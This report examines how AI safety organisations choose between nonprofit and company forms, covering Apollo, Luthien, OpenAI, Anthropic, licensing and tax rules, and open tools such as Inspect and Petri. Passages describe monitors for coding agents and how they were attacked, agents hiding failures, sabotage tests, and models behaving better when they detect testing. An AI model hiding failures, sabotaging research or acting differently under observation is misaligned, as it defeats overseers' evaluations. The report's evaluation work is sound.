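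One reader of his essay recommended almost the opposite approach. Successful start-ups often change direction at least once, the reader argued, so founders should first build whatever sells, then return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. Founders would not need a first product that is both safe and profitable, but the plan depends on their returning to safety after taking on investors and employees who joined a different business. Evidence on how often companies drift appears later in this report.

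Hobbhahn would like founders to be able to test the market before choosing a legal form. A funder could pay for six months of exploration, and the money would then become shares if the team started a PBC or a donation if it started a nonprofit.

### What a company learns from its customers

Other supporters of safety start-ups put more weight on customers than on investors. A company usually learns that its product is useless sooner than a grant-funded team does, because people don't buy it. Selling a tool can also spread it further than publishing a paper. An executive who would never read about AI monitoring can still approve buying a monitor, and a government can more easily require companies to use a tool that is already on sale.

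Companies can also offer staff shares, which helps them hire engineers who would otherwise go to an AI laboratory. But shares give those engineers a personal interest in profit, and Glaeser and Shleifer's argument for nonprofits was that people take fewer shortcuts when they can't keep the money saved.

Manifund, the donation website through which Inspect Evals raised its $50,000, also makes a case for companies. Its *Don't default to nonprofit* contrasts the three to twelve months between fundraising rounds with sales, which can give a company feedback within days or even seconds. Yet Manifund is itself a nonprofit, funded mostly by a 5% fee on donations, so its income falls if donors stop finding the site useful. Nonprofits can therefore get this kind of feedback too, as Transluce does when it sells Docent.

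A company learns from sales only what its customers can see, and customers notice a monitor's false alarms far more easily than the dangers it misses. A company that acts on their complaints may therefore make its monitor quieter and less safe.

Manifund also weighs growth against tax relief. A US donor who pays income tax at 37% can give $100 to a charity at the same personal cost as giving $63 to a company, so the charity gets about 59% more. Manifund thinks an extra 10% chance of growing to ten times the size is worth more than this. That chance would raise the organisation's expected size by 90%, and anything above about 6.5% would be enough to outweigh the tax relief. But Manifund offers the 10% only as an illustration, and a larger organisation is better for safety only if it still works on safety.

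### Benefits that a company can't charge for

Manifund sees a company as another way to do good, but customers pay it only for goods that it can withhold from people who don't pay, and only if they can afford them. Manifund therefore advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people could pay.

Safety tools often benefit bystanders as well as customers, and companies can still sell them. For example, a business will pay for a monitor that stops coding agents from leaking its passwords, which also protects its clients' data at no charge to them. Manifund's restriction does little harm in a case like this.

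A customer may choose too little caution when a failure would also harm other people. Suppose a monitor can pause an agent and ask an engineer to check its next command, at a cost of $5 in the engineer's time. If the command is harmful, the customer will lose $1,000 and outsiders will lose $9,000. A pause is worth the cost to the customer when the chance of harm is above 0.5%, because 0.5% of $1,000 is $5. If she also counted the outsiders' losses, she would want a pause whenever the chance was above 0.05%. A customer who considers only her own losses will therefore let through every command with a risk between 0.05% and 0.5%, and a company that wants her business will probably allow that setting.

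A law that made the customer pay for the outsiders' losses would remove this gap. Without one, the company might need a donor or a government to pay for the extra caution, and for features that protect only bystanders, such as an alarm for agents that harm other people while doing what their owner asked.

Bystanders could lose out if monitors make AI more profitable. Another reader of *The case for AGI safety products* asked whether businesses might use AI less if nobody built these tools, because they would know it was unreliable. Hobbhahn replied that good monitors would probably make some commercial uses of AI more effective, but were unlikely to speed up development of the most advanced systems, which hundreds of people at the laboratories work on full-time. The reader then pointed out that more useful products would also bring the laboratories more money to develop their next models.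 This effect is harder to dismiss than the direct technical one. Any successful monitor would have it, including a free one from a nonprofit, though a company has a stronger reason to encourage customers to use more agents.

Manifund's list of work that may belong in nonprofits includes research for publication, public advocacy, projects that can't grow and projects for people or animals that can't pay. Manifund also thinks that a watchdog for AI laboratories probably shouldn't take their money. Apollo is an awkward case because it tests the laboratories' models and, according to Manifund, sells safety services to laboratories or to companies using AI. Shortly before its conversion, Apollo argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay.

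### How Apollo Research became a company

Under Delaware law, which many US start-ups choose, an ordinary company becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC) by writing a public benefit into its charter. Shareholders with a majority of the votes must approve this, and a majority can later remove the public benefit. Before 2020, the law required two-thirds. A charity can't convert by such a vote, so its founders usually set up a new company, which buys what it needs from the charity at a fair price.

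Apollo had worked under a fiscal sponsor since 2023. When Apollo Research (2026) announced its change to a public benefit corporation (PBC) on 20 January, it said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Apollo thought safety research needed to be much larger to keep up with the risks, and that a PBC could grow more easily. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

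Donors had paid for much of Apollo's early work. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 for start-up costs, and Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2,178,700. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to move to the new company, which then paid the nonprofit the assessed amount. Apollo said it had told its funders since 2023 that it might convert. It hadn't decided the nonprofit's future but planned to spend the remaining money on the nonprofit's mission, for example by building up the field of evaluations.

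The investment firm 50Y led Apollo Research's first funding round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo said that these investors understood and supported its mission, and that others had wanted to invest more than it needed. It didn't say how much it had raised.

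To protect the mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, took the first of these seats, which gave him one of the board's three votes at the time. The mission directors' share would fall to one vote in five on a five-member board and return to one in three with the sixth member, so they can't form a majority on a board of three to six people. Apollo didn't mention a veto or explain who appoints mission directors. It promised further safeguards, but by early November 2026 its blog hadn't announced any.

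PBC status adds only a little to this. Manifund thinks it helps shield a company from investor pressure but is "definitely not sufficient". One reader of Hobbhahn's essay doubted it was worth having, because ordinary companies can also put long-term aims first and investors might like a PBC less. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, replied that no investor had seemed to care when Fulcrum raised its first funding as a PBC. He thought the same was true of a second company, but these are only two examples.

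### What Apollo has built since

Apollo promised to keep doing research and to build products in a separate part of the company. Donations would continue to pay for some of the research and governance work. By May, Apollo had a scheming research team, a governance team, and a monitoring team with its own research and product groups. Within the monitoring team, researchers develop a monitor, the product group puts it to use, and what they learn from users goes back into the research. By late November, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* listed Hobbhahn under monitoring and product, and Alexander Meinke as head of research.

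On the day of the conversion, Apollo said in *Apollo's product vision* (2026) that it had an early version of a tool for searching the logs of coding agents. It planned to move on to teams of agents and eventually to whole companies of agents, where badly chosen incentives might teach agents to hide their failures. This plan depends heavily on lessons from each stage carrying over to the next.

Apollo introduced the tool, Watcher, four weeks later in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026). Watcher looked for more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception and dangerous code, and flagged them for a person to review. A partnership with the networking company Tailscale gave it access to logs from across a customer's organisation. By May it could also block an agent's actions or steer the agent back to its task. Security teams set the firm limits and engineers choose the other settings, so the customer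 largely decides how cautious Watcher is.

By August, Apollo had made Watcher free, as it explained in *Watcher is now self-serve*. Developers install Watcher alongside Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and it scores each action before the agent takes it. Watcher lets the agent read files and make routine edits but blocks actions such as leaking a password or publishing private code. Apollo said it had based the default settings on tens of thousands of real coding sessions and tested them on its own data. Outsiders would need an independent test to know how much Watcher misses.

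A free tool can attract users, but that doesn't show they would pay. Hobbhahn had called monitoring the most obvious AGI safety product, while admitting that nobody had yet shown this in practice. Watcher still hadn't shown it when Apollo stopped charging for access.

Apollo has also published research that other companies can use. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* lists a research plan from May and two studies from July. In one study, researchers compared how well 16 language models judged the seriousness of coding agents' mistakes. In the other, they examined how to write good instructions for a monitor. Apollo still produces some public goods, partly with donors' help, even though customers don't need to pay for them.

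### Luthien's quicker conversion

Luthien, a smaller safety organisation, changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation (PBC) in early 2026 for more immediate reasons. It wanted to release products quickly because more and more programmers were using coding agents, and it found grants too slow. It was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts. It had also joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco start-up programme that ran from January to April and accepted only for-profits.

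Hobbhahn had named Seldon Lab as one of a few programmes that almost matched his idea of letting founders explore first and choose a legal form later, but Luthien had to choose first. Under Seldon's rule, a nonprofit couldn't have had the same support, but that doesn't show that a company was the better form for Luthien's work.

Luthien didn't have to buy anything from its nonprofit, because the founders had assigned their inventions directly to the new company. It talked to its existing donors and decided what to do with each grant individually. Its charter allows a separate body to elect a director who would protect the mission, but Luthien had postponed the appointment and set no deadline for it.

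For now, the founders' control is the main safeguard. Each of their shares carries seven times the usual vote, so they can outvote everyone else as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. That majority would also let them block a vote to give up PBC status. Their control protects the mission from investors but not from the founders themselves, whom Hobbhahn expects to make excuses. Both founders have signed pledges to keep to the mission. Apollo's arrangement is stronger in one respect, because its board already has an independent director.

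### Would someone else have built these tools?

Hobbhahn thinks the market will be too slow to produce safety tools on its own. People may be willing to pay for a product once it exists, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will invent it, and he thinks most AGI safety products are in this position. Someone could create the market now, whereas it might otherwise take years to appear. He sees some merit in the objection that ordinary companies should eventually make safety tools if customers really want them, so people who care mostly about safety could leave this to the market and do work that nobody will pay for.

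He also doubts that purely commercial firms would make good tools. Most of the people who understand the risks work in safety nonprofits or at frontier AI companies. A firm that only responds to its customers will fix a problem after it has hurt them, which is too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. He also thinks a firm without a mission would be quicker to drop safety work when something else paid better.

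Hobbhahn's argument requires enough demand to support a company but not so much that others rush in. Demand for coding-agent monitors may already be that high. Langfuse was selling general monitoring software before Apollo converted. By July 2026 Anthropic had its own monitor, auto mode, which decides whether Claude Code may take its next action, and by September OpenAI had Codex auto-review. The laboratories' monitors took only months to appear, but both laboratories employ safety researchers, so they aren't the uninformed firms Hobbhahn had in mind.

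Apollo then tested both monitors by attacking them in pilot projects with their makers, and in October it was working with OpenAI to fix the weaknesses it had found. It has since turned to examining AI systems from inside the laboratories that develop them. On 16 November it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI. Other companies had supplied monitors without Apollo, but at least one still needed outside help to find the flaws in its monitor.

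## The case for joining a nonprofit and a company

Apollo and Luthien put their work into companies and rely on independent directors or the founders' own votes to protect the mission. Some founders want stronger protection. They want to raise money by selling shares while someone with no financial stake controls the company's purpose or its technology.

A nonprofit can control a company, as at OpenAI, or a trust can choose some of the company's directors, as at Anthropic. A nonprofit can also own the code and patents and license them to a company. OpenAI and Anthropic need far more money than any maker of safety tools, but their histories show what investors will accept and what they try to remove.

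### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and its supporters pledged $1 billion. By 2019 it wanted billions more for computing power and staff. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law review article by Gad Weiss, describes how, to raise this money, OpenAI set up a company that could take investment but was fully controlled by the nonprofit's board. Most board members held no shares in the company. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit would get everything above it. The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

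OpenAI wanted the cap to spread the gains from AI widely and to give investors and employees less reason to chase profit at the expense of safety. But venture capital funds depend on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 50 start-ups, and 49 fail while one grows 200-fold. Without a cap, the fund gets back $200 million, four times what it invested. A cap of 100 times would cut that to $100 million, still twice its investment. A cap of 20 times, the rumoured figure for Microsoft's 2019 investment, would leave it with $20 million, a 60% loss.

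OpenAI's profit caps seem to have mattered to investors, although some critics thought the caps were too high to affect anyone. A $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 reportedly depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap within two years.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let a public benefit corporation run the business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. A campaign called Not For Private Gain, whose supporters included AI researchers and legal scholars, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. OpenAI revised it in May 2025 and completed the restructuring that October. The table draws on the comparison in the campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

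| | From 2019 | Proposed in December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the company | Full control, including management | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can block decisions on safety |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No special right |
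| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general oversee charities' assets, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California not to object to its recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out Delaware's conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This duty is much stricter than the usual one at a public benefit corporation, where directors balance the two. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model even if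 the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.

California's agreement with OpenAI (California Department of Justice, 2025) adds protection against a sale. The company needs the foundation's written approval before it sells its material assets or changes its mission. The foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of mission or control. He can use that time to go to court, but he has no veto under the agreement. The foundation has free access to the company's research, intellectual property and staff when it reasonably needs them, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

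Much of this depends on the foundation's special shares, which its board may choose to give up. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board a year after the deal. To overrule the company, those nine would have to reject decisions they may have helped to make. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had joined that September.

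Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With 26% of the shares, the foundation couldn't have blocked such a vote by itself. It could appoint the replacements, but directors might still hesitate to displease investors.

The foundation also has a financial interest. Nobody can pocket its wealth, but that wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's share price. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the promise of extra shares after a tenfold rise could make the foundation favour speed over caution. The foundation already has $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report from December.

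### What the courts have decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued over its move away from the nonprofit form. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Fortune (2026) reported that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

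The Daily Journal reported Musk's argument that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. When an organisation changes gradually, a donor who waits for clear proof of a breach may lose the right to sue over it.

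State attorneys general have continued to scrutinize OpenAI since then. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served the company with an investigative subpoena. California sued both the foundation and the company on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* describes the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition, and no court has tested them. California could win on those claims without a court ruling on whether the 2025 conditions work.

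### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a PBC with an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that elects some of its directors. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but this one exists to promote the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their successors for one-year terms. The trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. Weiss explains that their power to elect directors was designed to grow until it covered a majority of the board. They also received some protection against major changes to the company.

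The trust has a weaker legal duty on safety than OpenAI's directors do. Its trustees must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people Anthropic affects. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. Outsiders therefore can't check how large the majority has to be.

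A vacancy can also leave the trust without a majority. In early October 2026, the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four was empty. The board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive was entitled to break a tie.

Anthropic began the formal process of offering shares to the public by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* on 26 October 2026. Under the plan, the trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, so it would have to work through the directors it elects. The trust's special share carries no right to profits, which makes the trust more disinterested than the OpenAI Foundation.

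The seven founders will keep control of most other shareholder votes through a jointly owned company, which gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters however many shares the public buys, according to *Anthropic IPO*, Financial Express' review of the revised prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust would run the company only once enough founders had left. If he is right, the trust protects the mission much better against outside investors than against the founders.

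### Which protections survive investors

Weiss doubts that arrangements like these do much for the public. A board seat gives formal control, but a company also depends on people who can withdraw money, computing power or staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

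Weiss shows with a numerical example that even a perfectly public-spirited board may give in to an investor. Suppose a product would be worth 5 to society without an extra safety feature and 15 with it. An investor threatens to close the company by withholding money unless it releases the product now. The board releases it without the feature, because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses the 10 that the feature would have added. If the unfinished product would instead do harm worth 5, the board refuses and the company closes. Society then loses the safe version, which would have been worth 5.

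A maker of safety tools doesn't need computing power on OpenAI's scale, so it should be less dependent on a supplier like Microsoft. It could still be short of cash, and Weiss thinks investors have a particularly strong hold over young companies because they provide money in stages.

He is also sceptical of profit caps. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a start-up's technology or to sell it computing power, and a cap on dividends doesn't limit either benefit. Caps can also turn an investor against profitable safety work. Suppose a company would sell for $100 million, and an investor owns half of it, with her return capped at $50 million. A new safety feature would give the company an equal chance of selling for $80 million or $160 million, raising its average value to $120 million. The investor would get $40 million or, because of the cap, $50 million. Her average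 return would fall from $50 million to $45 million, so she would vote against the feature. Without the cap, her average would rise to $60 million.

Outside directors may also misjudge technical risks. Weiss expects founders to understand their own technology better than even well-qualified outsiders, who might block a safe product because they distrust the founders' motives. Much of the danger of a safety monitor lies in technical details, such as which attacks it misses, and a trust full of policy experts could easily overlook these details.

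Weiss thinks founders rarely need an unusual legal form, since the charter of an ordinary company can give a safety-minded shareholder a veto. He also worries that unfamiliar structures put investors off. Between 2013 and 2019, Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) received 707 investments, while venture capitalists made about 50,000 overall. But PBCs were new in Delaware at the start of that period, so these figures are weak evidence that investors avoided them.

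OpenAI dropped its profit caps after investors objected, which supports Weiss's view of them. The foundation's power to appoint directors lasted longer, perhaps because it doesn't affect investors until somebody uses it. The 2024 proposal left out even that power, and it was restored only after the attorneys general intervened. A small company can't count on similar help, because few officials would spend a year examining a start-up that sells monitoring software.

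Control of the board doesn't guarantee control of the technology, either. Microsoft's earlier licence excluded AGI, but Not For Private Gain found that this exclusion no longer applied after the restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verified that AGI had arrived, whichever came first.

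### A nonprofit that owns the tool

Weiss suggests asking which backer a start-up most needs to keep. A nonprofit that owns the start-up's main product is plausibly that backer. Suppose a nonprofit has built a monitor for AI agents, and a separate company wants to raise money and sell the monitor to businesses. Investors own the company, and the nonprofit licenses the monitor to it in return for royalties, which are payments for using the nonprofit's intellectual property.

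The nonprofit first has to make sure it owns the monitor. In the United States, an employer usually owns the copyright in code its employees write as part of their jobs. Contractors, volunteers and founders who began work before the nonprofit existed need to transfer their rights in writing, and so do the inventors named on any patent. One missing signature can leave the nonprofit without control over who may use a patent, because each co-owner of a US patent can normally license it without asking the others.

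After a few years, the company's improvements to the monitor may be worth more than the original. If the company owns them outright, the nonprofit may be left controlling an old version that nobody wants. The licence could require the company to hand over its improvements, but investors would probably resist. An easier compromise is for the company to keep them and give the nonprofit a permanent right to use them, and to pass them on to another company if the first one fails.

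The licence's field of use determines what the company may do with the monitor. The company might get the exclusive right to sell the monitor to businesses as a hosted service, which would stop the nonprofit from licensing a competitor to do the same. The nonprofit could keep the rights to research, independent testing and government use. It could then give the monitor to academics free of charge, or let an outside laboratory publish damaging test results.

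The exclusive licence should be short enough for the nonprofit to correct a mistake. One that lasted as long as the patents would be close to a sale. Five years might satisfy investors if the company could renew by meeting agreed targets. A sales target alone would reward only growth, so the nonprofit could also limit how many dangerous actions the monitor may miss in an independent test.

The licence also needs to state when rights return to the nonprofit. Possible triggers include unpaid royalties, failed safety tests, loss of PBC status and a sale of the company. The sale clause has to cover more than a transfer of the licence, because a buyer who acquires all the shares controls the licence without any transfer, and an exclusive sublicence can have much the same effect. Bankruptcy is a poor trigger because US law often stops one party from ending a contract just because the other has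 gone bankrupt. Earlier warning signs, such as missed payments, are safer triggers.

Ending the licence could destroy the company, leave its customers without a monitor and cut off the nonprofit's royalties. The nonprofit would face the same choice as the board in Weiss's example, and might tolerate a breach because the punishment would be worse than the breach itself. Smaller penalties are more believable. After a first serious breach, the company could lose its exclusive rights, which would let the nonprofit license a competitor. After a second, the licence could end, and customers would have six months to move.

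The nonprofit's rights to the monitor are of little use if only the company can run it. An independent agent can hold an up-to-date copy of the code, trained models and instructions, and release them to the nonprofit when the licence ends. Because copyright wouldn't stop the company from writing its own version, the nonprofit would also need a patent or a contract term limiting competing products.

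The nonprofit itself could also sell the technology. ARIA asked applicants how they would prevent this. Ordinary charity law only partly prevents it, because it generally allows a sale at a fair price, even to a buyer who doesn't care about safety. Founders can make such a sale harder by writing a ban into the nonprofit's charter and requiring a second, unrelated charity to approve any change to it. They could also promise to release each version under an open licence after, say, three years. A later owner couldn't take back copies already released, though the nonprofit would give up control over who used them.

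### The US tax rules

To keep its tax status, a US charity also must not let its profits go to insiders, and it may benefit a private company only incidentally, as a side effect of serving the public. The danger usually arises when the same people run the nonprofit and own shares in the company. If their company pays the nonprofit $500,000 for a licence worth $2 million, they have moved $1.5 million of charitable property into a business they own. They could owe penalty taxes, and the nonprofit could lose its charitable status.

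Directors with no stake in the company should therefore negotiate the licence, get an independent valuation (as Apollo did for its conversion), and record their reasons. The nonprofit also needs its own research programme, because an organisation can't qualify as a scientific charity if it does research only for the for-profit businesses that created it.

Charities normally pay tax on income from a business unrelated to their purpose, but royalties are usually exempt. If the company pays the nonprofit $1 million a year for the right to use the monitor, the nonprofit can normally keep it all. But if the nonprofit's engineers install the monitor or answer customers' questions, the fees for that work aren't royalties and may be taxable, so the two organizations should put those services in a separate contract.

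The nonprofit can lose the exemption if it controls the company, meaning it holds more than half of the company's shares by votes or value. Royalties from a controlled company are generally taxable to the extent that they reduce the company's taxable profit from business unrelated to the nonprofit's charitable purpose. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the tax on $1 million of royalties could be about $210,000. Combining OpenAI's kind of control with a royalty-paying licence may therefore lead to a tax bill.

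Ownership limits can be a bigger obstacle. A US private foundation, typically a charity with one main donor, usually can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that tax rules make foundation-owned companies rare in the United States, while Denmark has many. Most charities with broad public support are exempt from the limit, but a safety nonprofit with a single large funder should check whether it counts as a private foundation.

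### Can a charity license only safe developers?

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that a government could set up an independent body to hold patents, copyrights and trade secrets. Companies could use them only if they had proper governance and committed to safeguards. A charity that tried something similar with its safety tools could run into a rule about access to research.

A scientific charity must do research in the public interest. It can meet this test by making the resulting patents, copyrights and processes available to the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis", or in other ways, such as doing research for the government or publishing its findings. But even if it qualifies in another way, a charity that keeps control of more than an insubstantial part of its patents and copyrights must make them available to the public. This requirement is likely to apply to a nonprofit that keeps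 ownership of its monitor in order to control it.

The regulations allow an exclusive licence if it is the only practicable way for the public to benefit from an invention, provided the research also qualifies in one of those other ways. A new drug might meet this test, because no company would pay for clinical trials if its rivals could sell the same drug. A monitor that several companies could start selling next month probably wouldn't. The exclusive hosting licence described above is therefore risky for a scientific charity, even if researchers can use the code for free.

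A licence open to every safe developer has a better chance. The nonprofit could publish one set of requirements and accept anyone who met them. It could argue that any developer can choose to qualify, and that helping reckless developers would defeat its charitable purpose. But unaudited developers are part of the public too, and if an audit cost $200,000, the condition would also exclude careful small laboratories that couldn't afford one. The case would be weaker still if the nonprofit could reject applicants at its own discretion, especially if its founders' company was one of the few it approved.

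The law on this point is unsettled. The regulations don't define "nondiscriminatory" or mention safety conditions. A nonprofit can reduce the risk by publishing its findings, letting everyone use the code for research, and applying the safety condition only to commercial use. It might instead seek charitable status for educational or other charitable work. This rule may not apply there, but the limits on private benefit still would. A new nonprofit can also describe the planned licence in its application for charitable status, so that the tax authority sees the terms before investors put money into a company that depends on them.

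## The case for releasing safety tools without conditions

A charity that offers its tool to everyone on the same terms avoids the legal doubt about safety conditions. People who favour permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 also argue, more practically, that a safety tool does good only where somebody uses it. An engineer can install an MIT-licensed monitor right away, but if the licence requires an outside audit, she has to ask her company's lawyers first and may decide the monitor isn't worth the trouble.

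Even mild conditions add up. If each of four conditions drove away 10% of the remaining users, about a third of users would be lost. Suppose a tool does the same amount of good for every user, and a condition drives away a share *d* of them. To make up for the loss, the condition must raise the benefit to each remaining user by *d* / (1 − *d*). If 40% leave, the others must benefit 67% more.

The formula treats all users alike, but an audit requirement is most likely to drive away careless developers, and a monitor probably prevents more accidents at a careless company than at a careful one. If so, the formula understates the loss. These percentages are hypothetical, and the history of existing open tools gives only indirect evidence of the real ones.

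### How Inspect spread

The British government released Inspect in May 2024, hoping that people elsewhere would adapt the software and build on it. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* also argued that developers find open-source tools easier to integrate. By November more than 50 people had contributed, including, according to UK AISI, employees of other safety institutes and frontier laboratories. The UK AI Security Institute put the number of contributors at more than 240 in June 2026. Users of the code-sharing site GitHub had copied the project 286 times by August 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and 550 times by June 2026. Many people copy code without using it, so these figures are a better measure of interest than of use.

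Better evidence comes from two evaluators that gave up their own software. One of them, METR, had an open-source tool for running evaluations, but its *Vivaria* page now recommends Inspect for new projects. METR has since built a cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to Inspect itself.

Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework before it switched to Inspect. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it expected to lose some control over design, wait longer for new features and spend weeks rewriting old tests. But it would no longer have to solve problems that other teams were also solving, and it could share tests with partners without converting them, which it had found "quite painful". It tried Inspect for three months before committing.

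Apollo switched to Inspect mainly because of the support from Inspect's developers. They often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo also trusted them to maintain the software for at least a few years. The open licence let Apollo try the code and change it without asking permission, but it had little to do with the decision. A government paid for the developers' support, and Apollo might not have switched to the same code without that support.

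### Comparing results and checking the code

Two laboratories can get very different scores from the same test. In one exercise in Inspect's documentation, a model has three attempts to find hidden text on a computer. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A laboratory that allows one attempt would report 40%, while one that allows three would report 78%. If both publish their Inspect code, a reader can see why the scores differ, and each laboratory can rerun the other's test. If Inspect's licence excluded some laboratories, their results could not be compared in this way.

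Open code also lets outsiders look for mistakes. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) argues that Inspect earns trust because independent researchers can review it. Users of Inspect Evals found serious faults in its tests. Arcadia Impact reported that some tests crashed, some gave the model badly configured tools, and some did not detect cheating by the model. An update to an outside software package stopped others from working. Customers of a closed tool would have seen only the scores, which can look normal when a test is broken.

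Because AISI, METR and Apollo all use the Inspect framework, a bug in it could distort results at all three, and people might take their agreement as confirmation that the results are correct.

### Petri's main outside user

Petri came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, AISI used an early version, before the public release, to build tests for Sonnet 4.5. Petri later became a major part of how AISI tests whether models would sabotage AI research. When Anthropic announced the handover to Meridian Labs, it named AISI as an example of an outside user but did not say how many there were. There is therefore less evidence of wide use for Petri than for Inspect, though a government evaluator is an important user. AISI can use a tool from a company it evaluates partly because it can read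 and change the code.

Models can often tell when they are being tests, and may then behave better than they would in normal use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic tests and 70 new scenarios in January. Version 3.0 followed in May with an add-on, Dish, that gives the model the same instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. Publishing scenarios could make the problem worse, because they may end up in the training data of later models. Users can reduce this risk by writing their own scenarios and keeping them private.

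### ROOST's moderation tools

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that distributes free software for moderating online platforms. In *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, two of its staff, Blaede and Bertucio, argue, much as Apollo did, that platforms face similar problems and waste effort by solving them separately.

ROOST (2025) announced its first two tools in July 2025. Osprey applies a platform's own rules to activity as it happens, so it could block an account that sends hundreds of identical messages in a minute. Coop puts suspicious posts in a queue for human moderators. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. Discord built Osprey, so only Bluesky and Matrix are evidence that it has spread. Coop had 31 copies on GitHub in June 2026, and ROOST has since described how Kyodo, a small team, uses it.

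OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in partnership with ROOST. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. A platform writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model judges whether a message breaks it. The platform can change the policy without retraining the model. *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) mentions an event for developers to try the model but gives no usage figures.

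Coop is free, but a platform that uses it still has to pay for its own servers and engineers, which may explain why ROOST made reliability and easier installation priorities for the second half of 2026.

### Who looks after the tools

Most of these tools have changed hands.

| Tool | Who develops it now | Who has paid for the work | Who ran it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI and Meridian Labs | The British government, through AISI | AISI |
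| Inspect Evals | Generality Labs | AISI and private donors | Arcadia Impact |
| Petri | Meridian Labs | Anthropic, until the handover | Anthropic |
| Osprey | ROOST | Discord, then ROOST's backers | Discord |
| Coop | ROOST | Cove, then ROOST's backers | Cove, which sold it to ROOST |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody else |

JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and led its development at AISI, is now a founder at Meridian Labs. Anthropic didn't say who funds Meridian when it announced the Petri handover. When ROOST launched in February 2025, it said it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. Its backers included Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and charitable foundations.

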